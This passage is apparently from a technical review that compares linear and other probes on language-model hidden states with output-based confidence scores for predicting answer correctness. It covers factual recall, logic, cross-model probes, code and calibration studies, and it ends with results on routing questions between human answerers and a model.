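The best-known evidence in favour comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025). Its probe takes as input the hidden state at the *exact answer token*. In the reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city", that would be the state at "Canberra" rather than at the end of the sentence. In the main comparison, the probe had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95, depending on the model and task, compared with 0.59 to 0.89 for the best score from the outputs.

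The probe's advantage depended on training it with labelled answers from the same task. When Orgad and colleagues trained the probe on one data set and tested it on another, it rarely beat scores computed from the logits. A logit score needs no training, so a developer with a new task and no labels has little reason to prefer the probe.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared hidden states with outputs in a different way. For each question, they collect many candidate answers, score them all, and calculate

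K = the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher.

This measure is an AUROC within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure instead of half a success. Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, and which company made a product or released a record. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. If the reference answer did not come up, they added it to the candidates.

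Three of the tested scores came from the model's outputs: the total probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had processed the question and the candidate answer.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B's candidate answers included two correct ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Total probability ranked "BMW" first and ordered only three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.980 and ordered five pairs correctly, so K was 0.625. The probe ordered all eight pairs correctly.

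Over all questions, the probe had a higher average K than any output score in each of the 12 combinations of model and question type. Its relative gain over the best output score averaged 40%, but varied widely by model, from 14% for Llama to 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the gain was 12.5%.

These figures don't show how much better a performance predictor would be, because K compares answers to the same question, while a performance predictor has to compare answers to different questions. Suppose a score gives the correct answer 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.8 on one question, and 0.3 and 0.2 on another. K is 1 for both. But if the base model answered the first question incorrectly and the second correctly, the score would rank the error (0.8) above the success (0.3).

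The probe was also trained on labelled answers, but the output scores were not. Fitting a Platt curve to each score would not have changed K. A logistic regression on all three output scores might have raised it, but Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with each score separately. P(True) was the strongest output score in every setting, so a comparison with token probabilities alone would have shown an even larger advantage for the hidden states.

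The probe also improved answer selection by less than a reader might expect from the 40% figure. When Gekhman and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy was 22.3% with total probability and 23.7% with the probe. Always picking a correct answer when the samples contained one would have given 44.3%. They did not test P(True) this way.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This matters more for getting better answers out of a model than for predicting whether its answers are correct, because a performance predictor only has to judge the answers the model gives.

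### A threshold in the wrong place

Villuri and colleagues built a task in which a model's answers appear to contain no information. The model receives a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and must answer YES if the conclusion follows and NO if it doesn't. Half of the 1,200 conclusions are valid. The other half differ from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as a negation or a swapped name. Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion weights, answered YES to all of them, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

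Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states to separate valid from invalid conclusions. They tested it only on logical structures that were missing from its training data, and it had an AUROC of 0.964. Much of the same information was already in the output logits, which weakens the argument for whitebox access. The margin m between the logits for YES and NO had an AUROC of 0.887 with no training.

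The model answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. Every margin was positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES. Valid conclusions still tended to have higher margins than invalid ones, which means the margins ranked the conclusions well but the threshold was too low. When Villuri and colleagues required a margin above about 2.93 for a YES, accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. They got the same accuracy by setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

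A one-score predictor can correct this kind of calibration error. Because the model always says YES, its answer is right exactly when the conclusion is valid, so 0.887 is also the AUROC for predicting from its confidence whether its answer is correct. A margin of 2.93 gives YES a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2.93)), or about 0.95, compared with NO, but a conclusion with a margin near the best threshold is about as likely to be invalid as valid. A Platt curve fitted to m can shift the whole scale so that margins near that threshold give a probability of about 0.5.

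The AUROCs below are for separating valid from invalid conclusions. In the maze task, the model reads a sequence of moves on a grid and judges a statement about the final position. The positions in false statements are the true endpoints of other sequences, so the model can't tell from the statement alone whether it is true.

| Task and model | Margin between YES and NO | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 |
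| Logic, Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Logic, Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Maze, 2 to 3 moves, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Maze, 4 to 6 moves, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the logic task, the probe's lead over the margin fell from 0.076 for the smallest model to 0.008 for the largest, calculated before rounding. Its biggest lead, 0.118, came on short mazes, where the model could partly work out the answer but its margin predicted correctness poorly. On longer mazes, neither score was much better than chance.

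The 4B and 8B models answer both YES and NO, so for them these figures no longer measure how well a score predicts success. A high margin means that the conclusion is probably valid, but the model may have answered NO, in which case it is probably wrong. A validity probe can still predict success when combined with the model's answer. If the probe gives a conclusion a probability v of being valid, a YES has a probability v of being right and a NO has a probability 1 − v.

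The 4B model was wrong on 82 of the 1,200 conclusions, and the probe was right on about 52 of those. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 93.2% for the model, so the probe must have been wrong on about 30 conclusions that the model judged correctly. A developer who followed the probe whenever the two disagreed would correct about 52 errors and introduce about 30 new ones.

Some of the probe's success also has little to do with logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input, a probe on the 0.6B model still had an AUROC of 0.817, against 0.962 with the premises. Many of the false conclusions apparently sound less plausible, especially the negated ones. When the false conclusion swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the AUROC fell to 0.592 without the premises, against 0.915 with them.

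The threshold error varies with the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's AUROC changed much less. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the 0.6B model's average margin almost exactly to zero and raised its accuracy to 81.9%. A threshold fitted for one phrasing worked less well for other phrasings, so a developer has to refit it when the prompt changes.

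Moving the threshold can't fix every prompt. When the 4B model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of words like YES and NO, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which means the ranking was nearly perfectly reversed. A Platt curve fitted to labelled answers from that prompt could correct this, because its slope would change sign.

A misplaced threshold also can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every score leaves K unchanged. The two results may differ because one task involves remembering facts and the other involves logic.

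Model size may also affect the probe's advantage, but there is little evidence on this. Most of these experiments use open models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Villuri and colleagues found that the advantage had almost disappeared by 8 billion weights. But in the factual test, the relative gap was nearly as large for Qwen3-32B as for the much smaller Llama model, so the advantage may not vanish with size on every task.

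### What the visible text already reveals

In the YES-or-NO format the answer is a single word, but in ordinary generation a predictor can also use the text of the answer. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion themselves, then compared probes with a predictor that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, its format and whether it was complete.

With answers graded by keyword overlap, the ten text features had an AUROC of 0.870 on new logical structures, compared with 0.856 for the probe. When two strong language models graded the answers instead, the text features reached 0.947 for the 4B model under a strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the probe reached 0.818 and 0.837. Combining the two sets of features gave no improvement.

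This happened because these models often failed by writing a fragment or half a conclusion, which is easy to see without reading any hidden states. The same ten features would probably do much worse on the factual questions of Gekhman and colleagues, where right and wrong answers are both short names. The result shows that a probe's AUROC has to be compared with that of a predictor that uses only the text, not that probes are useless for generated text. Such a predictor can do well when answers are long or badly formed.

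The grading method also mattered. Keyword overlap marked 15.7% of the answers as correct, compared with 5.5% for the language-model judges under the strict standard. Keyword grades partly measure an answer's wording, and hidden states contain plenty of information about wording, so a probe can predict the grades well without detecting whether the conclusion is right. Testing the probe on new logical structures does not expose this problem, because the keyword grades there contain the same error.

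Villuri and colleagues found a similar result for predictions made before the model started its answer. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new structures better than any probe did.

### Using another model's hidden states

If a probe mostly detects which questions are hard, it should not need the base model's own hidden states. Xiao and colleagues had already found that one language model could judge another's answers as well as its own. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) ran the equivalent test with probes, giving the same questions to several models and training a probe on each model's hidden states to predict whether one particular model would answer correctly. The hidden states come from the question alone, so the test compares hidden states from different models but does not compare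 them with output scores.

The base models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three data sets tested factual knowledge and two tested mathematics. The table shows the AUROC of a probe on the base model's own hidden states minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's hidden states, averaged over layers. Each cell gives the range across data sets.

| Base model | Facts, all questions | Facts, models disagree | Mathematics, all questions | Mathematics, models disagree |
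|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
| Qwen | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

Over all questions, Gemma was the only model whose own hidden states gave better predictions, and only for factual questions. Gemma's states were also usually the best outside source for predicting whether the other two models' factual answers were correct, so its advantage may come from generally more useful hidden states rather than special information about its own mistakes.

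Ashuach and colleagues argue that these averages can hide such information because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On average, two models both succeeded or both failed on 72% to 83% of the questions in each data set. If they do so on 80% of questions, a perfect predictor of one model's success would also predict the other model's success correctly 80% of the time. To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues tested the unchanged probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own states now gave better predictions in all nine cases on factual questions, but they still gave no consistent advantage in mathematics.

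The paper describes the factual advantage as about 5%. That is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC:

(own − other) / (1 − other).

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 was 6.8% of this distance, so the other model's probe must have had an AUROC of about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same calculation, every own-state probe on these factual subsets had an AUROC between roughly 0.50 and 0.57. The advantage is statistically significant, but the predictions are poor. The three smaller models had larger gains, of 0.030 to 0.081, in a comparison that used each probe's best layer and also included Qwen-3-32B.

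The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage by design, because any signal the probe picks up about the other model's success is misleading on every question in the subset. The subset is therefore useful for testing whether a model's hidden states contain information specific to that model, and they apparently do for facts. It is a poor guide to how much a developer would gain, because nobody can select these questions without already knowing which answers are right. The results for all questions are a better guide, and they show a gain of at most 0.021.

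The type of probe made little difference. Neural-network probes also gave each model an advantage on its own factual answers in all nine cases where the models disagreed, and none in mathematics. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this advantage reflects whether a model has retrieved a fact from memory, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself. That would fit the large gap on factual questions and the small one on logic in the two earlier studies, although those tasks differ in other ways.

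### Code models

Unit tests clearly show whether a program passes or fails, so code is useful for comparing probes with confidence scores. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies diffusion language models, which start with masked tokens and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Its probe subtracts the average hidden state of failing programs from that of passing ones to get a direction, then scores a new program by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

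They compared only attempts at the same problem, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising easy problems. They tested the probe against output scores on the same programs in two models, with the following AUROCs.

| Model | Problems and attempts | Output score | AUROC, output score | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder-7B, diffusion | 19 and 95 | token entropy, negated | 0.838 | 0.842 |
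| DiffuCoder-7B, diffusion | 19 and 95 | log-probability, program masked | 0.798 | 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, left to right | 56 and 448 | log-probability | 0.703 | 0.677 |

The probe's AUROC was 0.004 higher than that of the best output score in one model and 0.026 lower in the other. These figures slightly overstate the probe's performance, because Miglani and colleagues chose the layer with the highest AUROC on the same programs they used for the final result. With only 19 problems for DiffuCoder, a difference of 0.004 is too small to show that the probe is better.

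The probe responded to more than style. When Miglani and colleagues made small changes to working programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", it separated, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.77, the programs that still passed from those that now failed. But they could not repair programs using the probe's direction, which indicates whether a program is likely to fail but not which line to change. DiffuCoder solved 15 of 30 tasks normally, 14 when they pushed its hidden states towards "passing" and 5 when they pushed them towards "failing".

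### Probes against calibrated scores

The studies so far mostly compare rankings. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) also compared the probabilities themselves. They trained a linear probe and a neural-network probe on a middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B, at the last token of its answer. They fitted a Platt curve to the output scores, which were the model's stated confidence, agreement among five sampled answers, the entropy of those answers, and a score the paper calls computed confidence.

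| Signal | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, Platt | Brier score, raw | Brier score, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Agreement | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Computed confidence | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |

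Without calibration, the two probes had clearly better Brier scores than the output scores, but the comparison was unfair because only the probes had learned from outcomes. Entropy was also on the wrong scale, since it is high when the model is unsure. After Platt scaling, all four output scores were better calibrated than either probe, and the linear probe's Brier score was only 0.003 better than that of the best output score.

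The linear probe had the lowest Brier score despite having the highest calibration error, so it must have separated right from wrong answers better than the other signals did. Its average calibration error of 0.072 means a squared calibration loss of at least 0.072², or about 0.005. If that error is not mostly sampling noise, a better calibrator could lower the probe's Brier score to about 0.179. The neural-network probe had a worse Brier score than the linear probe, despite being more complex.

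These calibration errors cover all the data sets together, which can hide large errors within each one. Shi and colleagues found that calibrating the output scores of commercial models on pooled data reduced the overall error to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within individual data sets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

Shi and colleagues also trained extra weights on Qwen3.5-9B to judge its answers from the question, the written reasoning and the final answer, much like the selector of Terven and colleagues. On an earlier collection of questions, the judge's average AUROC within data sets was 0.728, compared with 0.698 for agreement among five samples, a difference too small to rule out chance. The judge was more useful where the model repeated its mistakes. On SHADE-Arena, a test of spotting sabotage by AI agents, the model gave five identical answers for 62% of the items. The judge's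 AUROC was 0.665, compared with 0.560 for agreement. Without the written reasoning, the judge's average AUROC fell to 0.588, so it got much of its information from visible text.

### Choosing between a person and a model

The study mainly tested whether confidence scores can be used to decide when to use a person's answer instead of a model's. It used 3,957 questions from eight data sets, on tasks such as detecting deception and checking facts. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3%. The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and Sonnet was right and the majority wrong on 15.5%, so a perfect choice between the two would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

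As in a cascade of two models, the system has to find the questions that people answer better than the model does, which are not always the ones where the model's confidence is lowest. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence score, calibration method, and pairing of people with Sonnet or Google's Gemini. Their routing rules included choosing the more confident source (people or model), sending questions to people when the model's confidence was below a threshold, and fitting a logistic regression for each source. Even when they used the test data to pick the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

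Those 260 combinations used output scores, because Sonnet's and Gemini's weights are not public. Shi and colleagues tested routing with the linear probe on Qwen3.5-9B, taking the answer from either the model or the people, whichever had the higher calibrated confidence. The figures are accuracies in per cent. The eighth data set is missing because the probe had no calibrated scores for it.

| Data set | Model | People | Routing with linear probe | Perfect choice |
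|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attune, preferred replies | 41.0 | 46.1 | 48.3 | 62.1 |
| BBEH-Safety, reasoning | 40.3 | 39.9 | 40.3 | 56.7 |
| FACTS, fact questions | 7.9 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Liar's Bench, deception | 36.9 | 46.9 | 47.7 | 53.9 |
| Diff-Aware, fairness | 48.3 | 37.9 | 46.6 | 65.5 |
| SafeAgentBench, unsafe plans | 76.9 | 84.7 | 82.6 | 90.8 |
| SHADE-Arena, sabotage | 63.8 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 83.8 |

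Routing with the probe beat both sources on two data sets, matched the better one on two and did worse on three. On average it scored about half a point below the better single source, so access to hidden states did not solve the problem.

Shi and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the person's advantage over the model from Qwen's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answered. The probe beat both sources on BBEH-Safety, with 44.1%, and on Liar's Bench, with 47.7%, but on none of the other six data sets. It had only 794 training questions.
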